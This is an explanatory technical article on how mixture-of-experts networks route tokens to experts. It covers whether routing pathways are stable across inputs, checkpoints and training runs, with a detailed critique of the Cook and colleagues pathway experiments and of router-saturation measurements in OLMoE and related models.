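# Stable and inspectable pathways in mixture-of-experts networks, and how routing consistency is measured

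## How a mixture-of-experts network routes its input, and what a stable pathway would be

In a mixture-of-experts network, some layers contain several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small learned function, called the router, that picks a few of them to process each input. Because the other experts stay idle, engineers can add parameters (the numbers a network learns) without a proportional increase in computation. This has become a standard design for large language models. For example, Mixtral, which Mistral AI released in December 2023, has 47 billion parameters but uses 13 billion of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word).

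An observer can record which experts ran for each token at each mixture-of-experts layer. This list looks like a trace of how the network got from input to output. How useful it is depends on whether it stays the same when it should, and on whether people can learn anything about the network from it.

### One routing decision, step by step

Nearly all language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block first applies attention, which brings in information from other tokens in the text, and then a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that feed-forward network with a set of E experts. The input to this layer is the token's hidden state h, the vector of numbers that represents the token at that depth.

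Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, set out the calculation in a form that covers most recent models. The router is a matrix P with one row per expert, and it turns the hidden state into one score per expert:

$$g = P h$$

The softmax function usually converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

$$w_e = \frac{\exp(g_e)}{\sum_{j=1}^{E} \exp(g_j)}$$

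Top-k routing keeps the set S of the k experts with the highest scores and drops the rest. The layer's output is the sum of what the surviving experts compute, each multiplied by its weight:

$$y = \sum_{e \in S} w_e \, F_e(h)$$

Here F<sub>e</sub> is expert e, the set S is the routing decision, and w<sub>e</sub> is the routing weight of a chosen expert. The block adds y to the hidden state and passes the result to the next block, which has its own router and experts.

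If a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the exponentials of those scores are about 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum, 11.48, gives weights of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With k = 2, only the first two experts run, and their weights add up to 0.88. Models differ in whether they rescale these weights to add up to 1. OLMoE, an open model that runs 8 of the 64 experts in each layer, does not rescale them, according to the layer equation in *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024). Mixtral runs 2 of 8 experts per layer and applies the softmax after choosing the top 2 (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024, *Mixtral of Experts*), which would rescale the weights in the example to 0.73 and 0.27. *Mixture-of-Experts* (ElKady, Radwan and Raza, 2026) explains that without rescaling, a token with evenly spread scores would get a weak output merely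 because most of the weight fell on experts that did not run.

The choice of experts can change abruptly even though the scores vary smoothly. If the third expert's score rose from 0 to 0.99, it would still not be used, but at 1.01 it would replace the second expert entirely. Two almost identical hidden states can therefore be routed differently if they fall on opposite sides of a tie, and comparing their routing decisions will show a large difference where comparing their scores shows hardly any.

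There are also too many possible routes to tabulate. Mixtral uses two of eight experts at each of its 32 layers. That makes 28 possible pairs per layer, so a token could in principle take about 2 × 10<sup>46</sup> different routes. Researchers therefore summarize the routes, for instance by counting how often each expert runs on a body of text, or by following only the top-scoring expert at each layer, which gives the token's expert path.

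### Balancing, shared experts and softer mixtures

Routers trained without any constraint tend to keep selecting the same few experts. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini et al., 2017) describes a feedback loop in which an expert that the router selects often early in training learns faster than the others, so the router selects it even more. In the paper's 256-expert model without a correction for this, the busiest expert carried nearly 18 times the average load. Experts that receive no tokens take up memory without contributing to the output.

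The usual remedy is load balancing, often in the form of a penalty that designers add to the quantity that training minimises. A common version, which OLMoE uses, is

$$L_{\text{balance}} = E \sum_{e=1}^{E} f_e \, \bar{w}_e$$

where f<sub>e</sub> is the fraction of a batch's tokens that go to expert e and w̄<sub>e</sub> is the average softmax weight of that expert over the batch. With four experts and one expert per token, a perfectly even spread gives 4 × (4 × ¼ × ¼) = 1, while sending every token to a single expert with full weight gives 4. Some newer models manage without the penalty. They attach a bias to each expert's score, which rises when the expert gets too few tokens and falls when it gets too many; *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the Chinese company's models, describes a layer with such a bias.

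Balancing makes routes harder to interpret. ElKady and colleagues point out that it sends some tokens to experts that are not their best match. The routing record is the same whether an expert ran because it suited the token or because the balancing rule pushed traffic towards it.

Some designs also include shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's output. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses them because tokens sent to different experts often need some of the same knowledge, which several experts then learn separately. A shared expert is meant to absorb this common knowledge so that the routed experts can specialise. Muennighoff and colleagues tried one, found slightly worse performance and left it out of OLMoE. Shared experts also limit what can be learned from routes, because they do part of the work on every token but their selection never distinguishes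 one input from another. Attention is a larger gap, since the routing record does not cover it at all.

Some smaller networks combine the outputs of all their experts instead of selecting a few. In *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts*, Cook, Akarca and colleagues (2025) build layers with three experts each: two recurrent networks (networks that carry a memory from one timestep to the next) of 16 and 32 neurons, and a skip connection that performs no computation. The router gives all three a weight at every timestep, and an expert drops out only if its weight is zero. In the worked example above, top-2 routing would exclude the expert with weight 0.03, whereas this kind of network would let it contribute 3 per cent of the output. A route in such a network is a pattern of weights. Saying which experts the network used therefore requires a threshold, and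 experiments are needed to test whether a share below that threshold is negligible.

### Why people expected to be able to read the routes

A dense network, which runs all its parameters on every input, is hard to inspect. In Mixtral, the hidden state at one layer still consists of 4,096 continuous numbers, but the routing decision at that layer is a single discrete choice among 28 pairs of experts. Collecting this decision requires no extra computation because the network has to make it anyway.

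The other reason for hope was the belief that experts specialise. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) spell out the reasoning in *RouterInterp*. If mixture-of-experts models work well because each expert handles its own part of the data or its own type of computation, then it seems to follow that a person could understand the routing, with one expert for medical text, say, and another for mathematics. Specialisation doesn't guarantee this, and Lasy and colleagues think most of the trouble comes from that gap. An expert may specialise in a dozen unrelated things at once, so a simple label would be wrong.

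*Self-MoE* (2024) makes a strong claim for interpretable routing, describing the routed system's decisions as "interpretable and trustworthy". But that system has experts for named domains such as coding, reasoning and knowledge. Most mixture-of-experts language models don't assign domains to experts in advance, so any specialisation has to emerge in training.

The history of the idea explains some of the optimism. In 1991 Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, trained a handful of very simple experts to tell four vowels apart in recordings of 75 speakers. The vowels formed two easily confused pairs, and different experts specialised in different pairs, a division visible on a two-dimensional plot. In 2017 Shazeer and colleagues used a sparse version, with up to thousands of experts, in language models and translation systems. They reported experts that specialised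 by syntax or meaning, including one that ran when "a" introduced the object of a phrase about importance or leadership, as in "plays a critical". In 2024 Jiang and colleagues looked for subject specialists in Mixtral and were surprised to find no obvious ones. Biology and philosophy papers used the experts in very similar proportions. The patterns they did find were closer to syntax, such as the indentation in code.

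### What may vary while the routing stays the same

A pathway here is a group of experts that a network regularly uses together for a kind of input or task. "Regularly" can mean several things, because routing is stable when it stays the same while something else changes, and four different things may change.

The least demanding test of stability is to run the same input again. A trained model with a plain linear router computes the same scores from the same hidden state, so it should choose the same route each time. But Shazeer and colleagues add random noise to the scores, partly to help balance the load across experts, and this noise can change the route. Some systems also cap the number of tokens an expert can take in one batch and drop or redirect the surplus, so a token's route can depend on the other tokens in its batch.

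It is more interesting to compare different inputs from the same task, such as two biology abstracts or two trials of a memory task with different stimuli. High agreement between their routes means little on its own, because a router that sent every token to the same two experts would be perfectly stable but carry no information. The routes also have to differ between tasks. Some agreement is also expected by chance. Jiang and colleagues calculate that two random pairs drawn from eight experts share at least one member about 46 per cent of the time.

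The third kind of change is further training. Researchers compare how two checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training, route the same text. If routing settles early, the router may have quickly found a good way to divide the data, or the feedback loop that favours experts that take an early lead may have made an accidental division permanent.

The strictest requirement for a stable pathway is that the same routing should appear in a separate training run, meaning the complete training of a new model. Runs may differ in their seed (the number that fixes the random starting weights), the order of the data, the hardware or the rounding. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) tests the smallest of these differences. Some of its runs of a small 16-expert model differ only in how many processor threads did the arithmetic, and others continue from a checkpoint after a change to the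 last digit of a weight. If the experts divide the work in the same way across seeds, the data and the design probably produced that division. Otherwise, a description of one model's experts applies only to that model.

### Why expert numbers mean nothing between runs

Comparing separate runs has a difficulty that the other comparisons don't, because the numbering of experts is arbitrary. If experts 3 and 7 in a layer are swapped, along with rows 3 and 7 of the router matrix, every token still gets the same computation under different expert numbers. *COMET* (2023) states this as an identity: permuting the experts together with their weights leaves the layer's output unchanged. A layer with 8 experts has 40,320 equivalent numberings.

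Training assigns experts to different inputs more or less by accident. In the vowel experiment of Jacobs and colleagues, the gating network at first gave all experts equal weight, and they all moved towards the same compromise solution. They diverged only when some began to receive more error from one vowel pair than from the other, and which expert ended up with which pair depended on small early differences. Statisticians know this problem from mixture models as label switching, a term *CoCoAFusE* (2025) also uses. One of their remedies is to force an order on the experts, for example by the size of some coefficient.

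Expert numbers are arbitrary, so if expert 5 handles punctuation in one run and expert 2 handles it in the next, the two runs agree, even though a comparison by number would count a disagreement. Researchers must first relabel the experts by matching those of one run to those of the other. One way is to compare the experts' weights. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) defines a matching cost that ignores the order of the units inside each expert, since that order is also arbitrary. Another way is to pair experts that receive the same tokens. Expert numbers can't be compared between layers of a single model either, because expert 5 in one layer and expert 5 in the next are separate networks.

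Relabelling searches for the matching with the most agreement, so it finds some agreement even when the two runs are unrelated. With two experts and one choice per token, the better of the two possible matchings agrees on at least half of the tokens, however the runs routed them. A fair comparison has to apply the same search to random routing. Checkpoints of one run need no relabelling, because expert 5 remains expert 5 throughout training. The networks of Cook and colleagues don't need it either, because their experts differ in size and the 32-neuron expert can be recognised in every run.

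### What would make a route inspectable

A network is "inspectable" in a weak sense if we can print the list of experts. A stronger sense has three requirements, and a network can meet one without meeting another.

A person should be able to say what a route is for. This requirement is the easiest to meet, but also the easiest to get wrong. Shazeer and colleagues illustrated each expert with the inputs in a batch that had the highest routing weights for it. These are the clearest cases, and they don't show what the expert does with the many tokens that have lower weights.

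The description should also predict the routing on new inputs. Lasy and colleagues test this by giving a language model the written explanation of an expert and measuring how accurately the model predicts when that expert will run. In OLMoE each token uses 8 of 64 experts, so if the load were even, always guessing that a particular expert would stay idle would be right 87.5 per cent of the time. A score that penalises both misses and false alarms does not reward this guess.

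Finally, changing the route should change the network's behaviour in the way the description implies. An expert can run on a predictable set of tokens and still contribute nothing that other experts don't also supply. The direct check is to block an expert or force a different choice and see how the output changes. Cook and colleagues block the experts with low routing weights and measure whether the network can still do its tasks. This tests whether the remaining experts suffice, but testing a description requires a more specific result. If an expert's label is "indentation in Python code", blocking it should disrupt that indentation without affecting French verbs. A general fall in accuracy would show only that the network needed the expert for something.

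## Small networks trained on 82 tasks, and when pathways form in them

To find out whether separate training runs produce the same routing, researchers have to train the same network many times, which is very expensive with a large language model. Cook and colleagues could do this because their networks are tiny. One run takes about an hour on a single graphics card, and their paper covers 180 runs. They wanted to know how brain regions organise into pathways, and they used a mixture-of-experts network as a simple model, with experts in place of regions.

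Cook and colleagues write in their abstract that such regions "do not form processing pathways by themselves". Pathways formed once the researchers added three things to the training: a penalty for using large experts, a rule that reduces this penalty on tasks the network can't yet do, and random removal of experts with low weights.

### The network and its tasks

The network stacks three of the layers already described, each with a 32-neuron recurrent network (the complex expert), a 16-neuron one (the simple expert) and a skip connection. The recurrent networks are gated recurrent units, in which learned gates control how much of the old memory each new input overwrites. Because there is no attention or anything else between the layers, the routing record covers more of the computation than in a transformer.

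It does not cover the routers, which are large. Each router is a gated recurrent unit with 64 neurons, twice the size of the biggest expert in its layer. It has a memory, so its routing weights can depend on everything that came earlier. To measure how hard the tasks are, the researchers trained separate networks of this type and size on one task at a time until they reached 99 per cent accuracy. A router is therefore big enough to do much of the work itself, and the only record of that work is three routing weights per timestep.

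The tasks come from Mod-Cog, a set of 82 exercises that extends an earlier collection of 20. A trial lasts 0.8 to 3 simulated seconds, and the network receives a new input every tenth of a second. Each input has a fixation signal, two stimulus channels of 16 numbers each, and a label for the current task. While the fixation signal is on, the correct output is zero. After it goes off, the network must choose one of 16 answers. In the simplest tasks, it only reports the value it received. In others, it must compare the average strength of noisy stimuli, hold information over a delay, or produce an answer that drifts steadily in one direction.

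The task label makes it easier for pathways to form. The first router receives the task's identity at every timestep, so it could learn one route per label without using the stimuli. A language model's router usually gets no label marking a passage as biology or law.

### Three criteria, and a score for the cost of a route

Cook and colleagues require pathways to be consistent, self-sufficient and distinct. Pathways are consistent if two networks trained on the same tasks end up with similar ones. A pathway is self-sufficient if removing the experts outside it leaves performance largely intact. Pathways are distinct if they differ from one another within a network and the network reuses each one for a group of similar tasks.

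To compare runs, the researchers reduce a network's routing on each task to a single number, the Learned Pathway Complexity (LPC):

$$\mathrm{LPC}_i = \frac{1}{T_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \sum_{j \in E} w_{i,j,t}\, s_j^2$$

Here T<sub>i</sub> is the number of timesteps in task i, w<sub>i,j,t</sub> is the weight that the router gives to expert j at timestep t, and s<sub>j</sub> is the number of neurons in that expert. The skip connection has size 0. The size is squared because the memory needed to store an expert's connections grows with the square of its size. The squared size is 256 for the simple expert and 1,024 for the complex one. If a router gives 0.7 to the skip connection, 0.2 to the simple expert and 0.1 to the complex one, the layer scores 0.2 × 256 + 0.1 × 1,024 = 153.6 at that timestep.

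Cook, Akarca and colleagues (2025) sum the score over all layers in *Brain-Like Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts*, a shorter conference paper with five runs per condition. The score can therefore range from 0, with all the weight on skip connections, to 3,072. An even three-way split in every layer would score 1,280.

A low score doesn't mean that the network did less computation. The router's softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so all three experts run at every timestep unless the researchers switch one off.

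### What made separate runs agree

Cook and colleagues trained 20 baseline networks from different random starting weights, ran each on 50 trials of every task and recorded the routing weights. This gave each network a list of 82 scores, one per task. They then correlated the lists for every pair of networks. A correlation near 1 would mean that tasks whose routes had high scores in one network also had high scores in the other. The average correlation was 0.03, so the scores from one baseline network barely help predict those from another.

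The researchers then added the LPC of each task to the training loss, the quantity that training minimises, after multiplying it by a small constant α of 0.00001. This raised the average correlation to 0.15. A flat charge of this kind has an obvious weakness, because a network can avoid it by sending everything through the skip connections, which costs nothing and solves nothing. They therefore divided the charge for each task by the network's current loss on that task. With ℓ<sub>i</sub> for the loss on the answers to task i, each task now adds this amount to the total:

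$$\ell_i + \frac{\alpha\,\mathrm{LPC}_i}{\ell_i + \varepsilon}$$

The small number ε only prevents a division by zero. Suppose a route has an unscaled penalty of 800, which is in the middle of the range that the shorter paper plots for networks trained this way. While the task loss is still 1, the scaled penalty is 0.008 and has little effect. When the loss has fallen to 0.05, the scaled penalty is 0.16, more than three times the loss itself. The penalty therefore pushes the network towards experts with lower penalties mostly after it has learned the task. With this scaling, the average correlation between runs rose to 0.71.

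For a fixed route, the sum in this formula is smallest when ℓ is about the square root of α times the LPC, or 0.09 in this example, and any further improvement on the task increases the sum. Unless the training code treats the denominator as a constant, training would stop before the network perfects a task, at a level of error that depends on the route's LPC. The loss itself therefore links LPC to task performance, which complicates the interpretation of the 0.71.

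### Removing the experts with low weights

Two runs can have matching routes and still depend on experts that those routes seem to leave out. To test this, the researchers blocked every expert whose weight was below 0.025. In networks trained without dropout, average accuracy fell from 98.2 to 16.4 per cent. Ignoring those experts as negligible would therefore give a badly mistaken account of how these networks solve their tasks.

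The size of the experts' outputs may explain part of this collapse. The paper describes such an expert as contributing 2.5 per cent or less to the layer's output, but that is true only if all experts produce outputs of similar size. These experts use ReLU activations, which set no upper limit on their outputs, so an expert with a weight of 0.02 can still contribute a lot if its outputs are large enough. The routing penalty depends only on the weights, so a network could reduce it by giving the complex expert a smaller weight and larger outputs.

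The remedy was expert dropout, which randomly switches off experts with low weights during training. (Language models also use dropout on experts, for other reasons.) The probability of switching off expert j at a given timestep is

$$p_j = \beta\left(1 - \frac{w_j}{\gamma}\right) \quad \text{if } w_j < \gamma, \qquad p_j = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The researchers set γ to 0.1 and, after some tests, β to 0.8. An expert with a weight of 0.05 then drops out with probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, and one with a weight of 0.01 drops out with probability 0.72. Experts with a weight of 0.1 or more always stay. A network trained this way can't rely on small contributions, because they are often missing.

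To choose β, Cook and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 11 values from 0 to 1 and blocked experts below various thresholds up to 0.25. At β = 0.8, removing the low-weight experts reduced accuracy from 85.8 to 74.4 per cent, according to the paper's text. A figure caption gives 86.5 and 77.7 per cent, and 15.1 rather than 16.4 for the networks without dropout. The version published at NeurIPS has the same numbers as the text. The differences are too small to affect the conclusion.

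A loss of 11 points is far better than one of 82, but it isn't negligible. Removing experts with very small weights still raises the share of wrong answers from about 14 to about 26 per cent. Even before any experts were removed, dropout in this test raised the share of wrong answers from about 2 to about 14 per cent. It also reduced the agreement between runs from 0.71 to 0.51, though this is still well above the baseline.

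It is also unclear which networks collapsed. The paper calls them baseline models, but then says they learn replicable routing patterns without having pathways yet. The baseline networks had no replicable patterns, with a correlation of 0.03, so this description fits networks that already had the routing charge. If those were the networks tested, the charge alone made routes repeatable but not self-sufficient.

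### Which tasks share a route

To see whether the pathways were distinct, Cook and colleagues divided each trial into three periods (before the stimulus, during it and during the response) and averaged each expert's weight within each period. With three experts in each of three layers, this gave 27 numbers per task. They then used k-means clustering to sort the 82 tasks into ten groups based on how similar these numbers were.

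In the full model, with the scaled charge and dropout, the skip connections received most of the routing weight before the stimulus. For most tasks this continued while the stimulus was present, and the groups of tasks differed mainly in the response period. In one trial of a simple task, plotted in the appendix, the network used skip connections until it had to answer, then switched to the simple experts in layers 1 and 2 while layer 3 continued to skip. In a trial of a harder task, also plotted there, it changed routes several times. The complex experts' average weight was only 0.11 even in the group of tasks that used them most.

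The routes during the stimulus period are harder to interpret than they look. A skip connection has no memory, so if a task requires the network to remember a stimulus after it has gone, something else must store it. The recurrent experts keep updating their memories even while their weights are low, and the routers have memories too. A record that shows mostly "skip" during this period may therefore miss the step that the later answer depends on.

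The full model sorted its tasks into a few large groups, some with more than 20 tasks, and many small ones. The baseline groups were more even in size. The researchers take this as a sign that the baseline has less distinct routes, and they support it by showing that the largest group in each run was significantly bigger in the full model (p = 0.014). But group size is a weak measure of distinctness. K-means returns ten groups whenever it is set to find ten, and a network with ten equal groups that used entirely different experts would be as distinct as possible but fail this test. The plots of expert weights are better evidence, because they show rather similar combinations of experts across the baseline groups and clearer contrasts in the full model.

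### Harder tasks and costlier routes

In humans and monkeys, a network of frontal and parietal regions called the multiple-demand system becomes active during almost any difficult task. People with damage there struggle with hard tasks but can usually manage easy ones. Cook and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their networks. They measured a task's difficulty by the number of training steps a separate 64-neuron network needed to learn it.

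They also looked at how the routes changed during learning. Animals often need the cortex to learn a complex skill but can later perform it with simpler regions below the cortex. The corresponding prediction is that hard tasks should first move to more expensive routes and then gradually to cheaper ones. Cook and colleagues report these correlations, along with average accuracy, for several versions of the training:

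| Training | Accuracy | Difficulty vs. cost of route | Difficulty vs. rise in cost early in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 91.1% | −0.01 | −0.49 |
| Full model | 83.0% | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Without expert dropout | 90.1% | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Charge ten times weaker | 89.7% | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Charge ten times stronger | 69.0% | −0.57 | −0.37 |

In the full model, harder tasks took more heavily penalized routes, and the penalty on their routes rose more in the first tenth of training. Neither pattern appeared in the baseline. But both depend on the penalty's strength. When it was ten times stronger, hard tasks instead took the least penalized routes, probably because the penalty outweighed anything the network could gain by learning them. The researchers chose the strength, α, by trial, as the value that best balanced accuracy against low-penalty routes, and they suggest that future work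 find a better method. The match with the brain therefore holds only for a certain range of penalty strengths.

The table also shows that removing the dropout or weakening the charge brings accuracy back to about 90 per cent, so neither seems to lower accuracy much unless the other is at full strength. These accuracies come from a different evaluation than the 98.2 per cent in the removal test, so they aren't directly comparable with it.

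For the lesion test, the researchers disabled the complex expert in every layer. The full model still solved simple tasks with high accuracy but lost much of its accuracy on difficult ones, as patients with damage to the multiple-demand system do. The baseline fell almost to chance on all tasks. This contrast is less informative than it seems, because networks trained without dropout may collapse when they lose any expert. A better comparison would be a network with expert dropout but no routing penalty. If that network could still solve simple tasks after the lesion, dropout would explain the result without the link between difficulty and the routing penalty.

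Cook and colleagues' explanation for the baseline's behaviour during learning also has a gap. They write that the baseline moves tasks it can't solve to simpler pathways to reduce the routing loss, but they define the baseline as having no routing loss. The explanation would suit a network with the flat, unscaled routing loss.

### What agreement in cost leaves open

The correlation of 0.71, or 0.51 with dropout, is the main evidence that separate runs form the same pathways. But it compares scores for how much computation the routes use, and different routes can have the same score. A layer scores 256 if it gives its full weight to the simple expert, or if it gives 0.75 to the skip connection and 0.25 to the complex expert. One network might also do most of its computation in the first layer and another in the third, with the same total score. Two runs could therefore give every task the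 same score without routing any task the same way. Correlating the weights expert by expert and layer by layer would have been a direct comparison, and an easy one, since these experts need no relabelling.

The baseline's 0.03 is also ambiguous. It may show that baseline routers hardly distinguish between tasks, rather than that routers from different runs learn different distinctions. If 20 routers sent every task along the same route, the costs would hardly differ between tasks. Any remaining differences would be noise, so the correlation between runs would be close to zero even though the routes were the same. Some evidence supports this reading. The baseline groups used similar combinations of experts, and the baseline scores plotted in the shorter paper range from roughly 1,200 to 1,600, where an even split would give 1,280.

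Runs could also agree because some tasks are harder than others. The scaled charge is light on tasks where the loss stays high, so hard tasks can keep high-cost routes in every run. Difficulty correlates with cost at 0.54 in the full model. If two runs had only difficulty in common, and each followed it that closely, their costs would correlate at about 0.54 × 0.54 = 0.29. The observed correlation is 0.51, so by this rough calculation, this measure of difficulty probably accounts for no more than about half of the agreement. However, the measure is the number of steps another network needs, which only approximates how hard a task is for these networks, and a better one might explain more.

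Task timing could also produce some of the agreement between runs. The full model mostly skips until it has to answer, and the LPC averages over all timesteps, so a task tends to score higher when the response period takes up more of the trial. If the response takes up half the trial in one task and a quarter in another, the first task's LPC will be about twice as high even if the network uses the same experts for both answers. The task sets this proportion, so it is the same in every run. Comparing LPCs computed over the response period alone would remove the effect.

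The paper also does not report how much routing varies between trials of the same task. Cook and colleagues average routing over 50 trials before making any comparisons, and the appendix shows one trial from each of two tasks. The same average route, and therefore the same LPC, could come from a network that uses one route on every trial or from one that switches between two routes depending on the stimulus.

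The other two criteria partly make up for this. The removal test intervenes in the network and measures its answers instead of using the cost score, and it shows a large difference between networks with and without dropout. The clustering uses the expert weights themselves, so it can distinguish two routes with the same cost score. Together, these criteria provide good evidence that the full model has a set of routes for different tasks, and that these routes mostly work without the low-weight experts. The evidence that another training run would produce the same routes is weaker because it rests mainly on the cost score.

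Cook and colleagues acknowledge that they need three separate tests to identify a pathway and would prefer a single measure. They also note that their tasks are simple, that their networks are small, and that signals can't return to earlier layers, as they can in the brain. They say they have yet to test whether the charge would work in larger networks.

A penalty based on the LPC would have to be defined differently for most language models, because their routed experts usually all have the same size s. If the routing weights add up to one, every route through a layer contributes exactly s² to the LPC. The LPC would then be the same for all tokens, and the penalty would not favor any expert over another. The paper describes the penalty as a task-driven form of load balancing, but unlike the usual balancing penalty, it concentrates the weight on the smallest experts.

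### When modules specialise in other small networks

Other experiments also show that separate modules don't automatically take on separate functions. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network of two recurrent halves with 100 neurons each. Each half received its own handwritten digit. The network had to return one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. The task is easy to divide, because each half can recognise its own digit and needs to send the other half only whether that digit is odd or even. Béna and Goodman varied the number of connections between the halves from one in each direction to all 10,000.

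They measured specialisation in three ways. They retrained a small readout to see how well each half could identify each digit. They searched for the 5 per cent of weights that best recognised one digit and counted how many lay in each half. They also checked how similar a half's activity stayed when one digit was fixed and the other changed. All three measures rose as the connections became sparser. On the readout and activity measures, specialisation appeared only when fewer than about 1 per cent of the possible connections remained, while the weight search showed a substantial increase starting at about 11 per cent. The network could look clearly modular, with more than 80 per cent of the connections missing, and still have little or no division of labour.

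*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) extended this to several architectures. Specialisation emerged only when features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and mostly when the network had few resources. The results of Cook and colleagues are consistent with these findings, because Mod-Cog's labels make its tasks easy to separate and the routing penalty in a sense makes large experts scarce. Béna and Goodman also found that specialisation changes over time, depending on when information passes between modules and how much can pass. They conclude that a static notion of specialisation is probably too simple. The same caution applies to an LPC averaged over a whole trial.

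Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie raised the underlying question in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022). Recent work on recurrent networks suggests that it often isn't. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* used a working-memory task with two independent channels. Although the channels were independent, networks developed mixed responses to both unless training also minimised the information that two groups of neurons shared. With that constraint, the groups differed first in function and later in structure.

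*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026) uses a training curriculum, rather than relying on spontaneous specialisation, to produce four experts that correspond to known brain networks. In *SpecDrop*, Wang and Lei (2026) question whether learned routers are useful. They report that a network with a learned router can perform worse than one with the same total number of parameters that weights all its experts equally instead of routing.

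## When expert assignments settle during training

Comparing routing across checkpoints from a single training run of a large language model shows when the router stops moving tokens from one expert to another.

### Router saturation in OLMoE

In 2024 Muennighoff and colleagues introduced a measure for this called router saturation. They ran the same text through an intermediate checkpoint and the final one, and counted how many of each token's experts appeared in both routing decisions:

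$$\text{saturation}(t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|S_i^{(t)} \cap S_i^{(T)}|}{k}$$

Here N is the number of tokens, S<sub>i</sub><sup>(t)</sup> is the set of k experts the router chooses for token i at checkpoint t, and T is the final checkpoint. If a token used experts 1 to 8 at an early checkpoint and experts 3 to 10 at the final one, six of the eight match, so its score is 75 per cent.

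OLMoE runs 8 of 64 experts per layer for each token, so two unrelated routers would agree on an average of 12.5 per cent of their choices if the load were even. The load was nearly even on the web text used for this test. After pretraining (the main phase of training, on general text), the balancing penalty on text from that source was 9.09, compared with 8 for a perfectly even load.

Muennighoff and colleagues looked at checkpoints from 1, 10, 20 and 40 per cent of the way through pretraining. By the first checkpoint, after 5,000 steps and 20 billion tokens, saturation had already reached about 60 per cent in some layers. At 40 per cent of pretraining it reached about 80 per cent. The first checkpoint is labelled 1 per cent, but 20 billion tokens is only about 0.4 per cent of the 5.1 trillion in the whole run. The choice of the single top-scoring expert, for which chance agreement is 1.6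 per cent, settled more slowly.

Later layers settled earlier, and the first layer was much slower than the rest. Muennighoff and colleagues connect this with DeepSeekMoE, which has no experts in its first layer because the load there took longer to balance. While tokens keep moving between experts, one expert can suddenly receive far more of them than the others.

The 60 per cent figure means that an average of 4.8 of the 8 experts match the final set, and only the fastest layers reached that level. The researchers' conclusion that the model "already uses the same 8 experts" as it will at the end is therefore too strong. Some of those matches would also occur by chance. On a scale where chance is 0 and full agreement is 100, the two figures become 54 and 77, so a good part of the routing still changed after the 40 per cent mark, even in the fastest layers. Saturation also doesn't measure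 the routing weights, which can change while the set of experts stays the same.

### Shorter runs and their own end points

Kang, Yu and Xiong (2025), in *FLAME-MoE*, applied the same measure to a newer family of models and released all the checkpoints. The largest model has 10.3 billion parameters and uses 1.7 billion per token. It has 64 experts per layer and runs 8 per token, 6 chosen by the router and 2 shared. By the middle of training, most layers agreed with the final checkpoint on more than 70 per cent of choices. Deeper layers again tended to settle sooner. The first layer has no experts, so we can't tell from these models whether it would again have been slow to settle.

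FLAME-MoE reports higher agreement for the top one or two experts alone than for all eight, which contradicts OLMoE. The reason is unclear. Chance agreement is lower for smaller sets, so correcting for it would widen the gap.

The two sets of percentages are hard to compare because the runs differ so much in length. The largest FLAME-MoE model trained on 23.1 billion tokens, hardly more than OLMoE had trained on by its first measured checkpoint. FLAME-MoE's routing looked mostly settled halfway through training, after fewer than 12 billion tokens, while OLMoE's routing after 20 billion tokens still differed from its final routing in at least 40 per cent of choices. Saturation measures how much the routing changed between a checkpoint and the end of training, so FLAME-MoE's halfway checkpoint would probably have scored lower if training had continued for another trillion tokens.

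### Comparing neighbouring checkpoints

Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, compared each checkpoint with the one 200 steps before it, so their measure doesn't depend on the end point. They recorded how many tokens in a fixed batch of 16,384 tokens of web text kept the same top-scoring expert, averaged over the layers.

Jha and colleagues' smallest models use 80 million parameters per token. In the version with 64 experts, 4 of which run for each token, the share of tokens that kept their top expert was at chance level at the first checkpoint. It rose to 60 per cent at the next, a tenth of the way through training, then stayed above 90 per cent throughout the second half and ended above 95 per cent. The researchers call this ossification, and they found similar patterns in every model size and configuration they tested.

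Even when 95 per cent of tokens keep the same expert between checkpoints 200 steps apart, many tokens may change expert over a longer period. If a new random 5 per cent of tokens changed expert in each interval, about 40 per cent would have changed at least once after ten intervals. If the same borderline tokens kept switching back and forth, almost all the others would have kept their original expert. Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one gives 95 per cent agreement in both cases.

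*Grouter* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, counting a token as stable only if its whole set of experts is identical at neighbouring checkpoints. If a token has eight experts and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of staying, the whole set stays the same only 66 per cent of the time. This test may partly explain why Xu and colleagues, in their introduction, describe routing as highly unstable "even after extensive training". In an appendix, however, they report that routing in their 550-million-parameter model was volatile early on and then gradually converged.

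They also differ from the other studies in arguing that deeper layers fluctuate more, because small deviations in early layers grow as they pass through the network. In both OLMoE and FLAME-MoE, the deeper layers settled first.

### Routing fluctuation and frozen routers

Before anyone measured saturation, *StableMoE* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2022) argued that unstable routing wastes training data. If the router sends a token to expert 3 for the first half of training and to expert 9 after that, the finished model processes that token without using what expert 3 learned from it.

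"StableMoE: Stable Routing Strategy for Mixture of Experts" measures how long tokens keep changing experts by finding each token's last fluctuation step, the last step at which its expert differed from its final one. The paper applies this measure to BASE Layer, an earlier design that gives each token one expert and balances the load with an auction algorithm. Assignments were checked every 500 steps during a 60,000-step run. After 20 per cent of training, 40.9 per cent of tokens had not yet settled on their final expert. The figure was 29.1 per cent at the halfway point and 15.4 per cent after 80 per cent of training.

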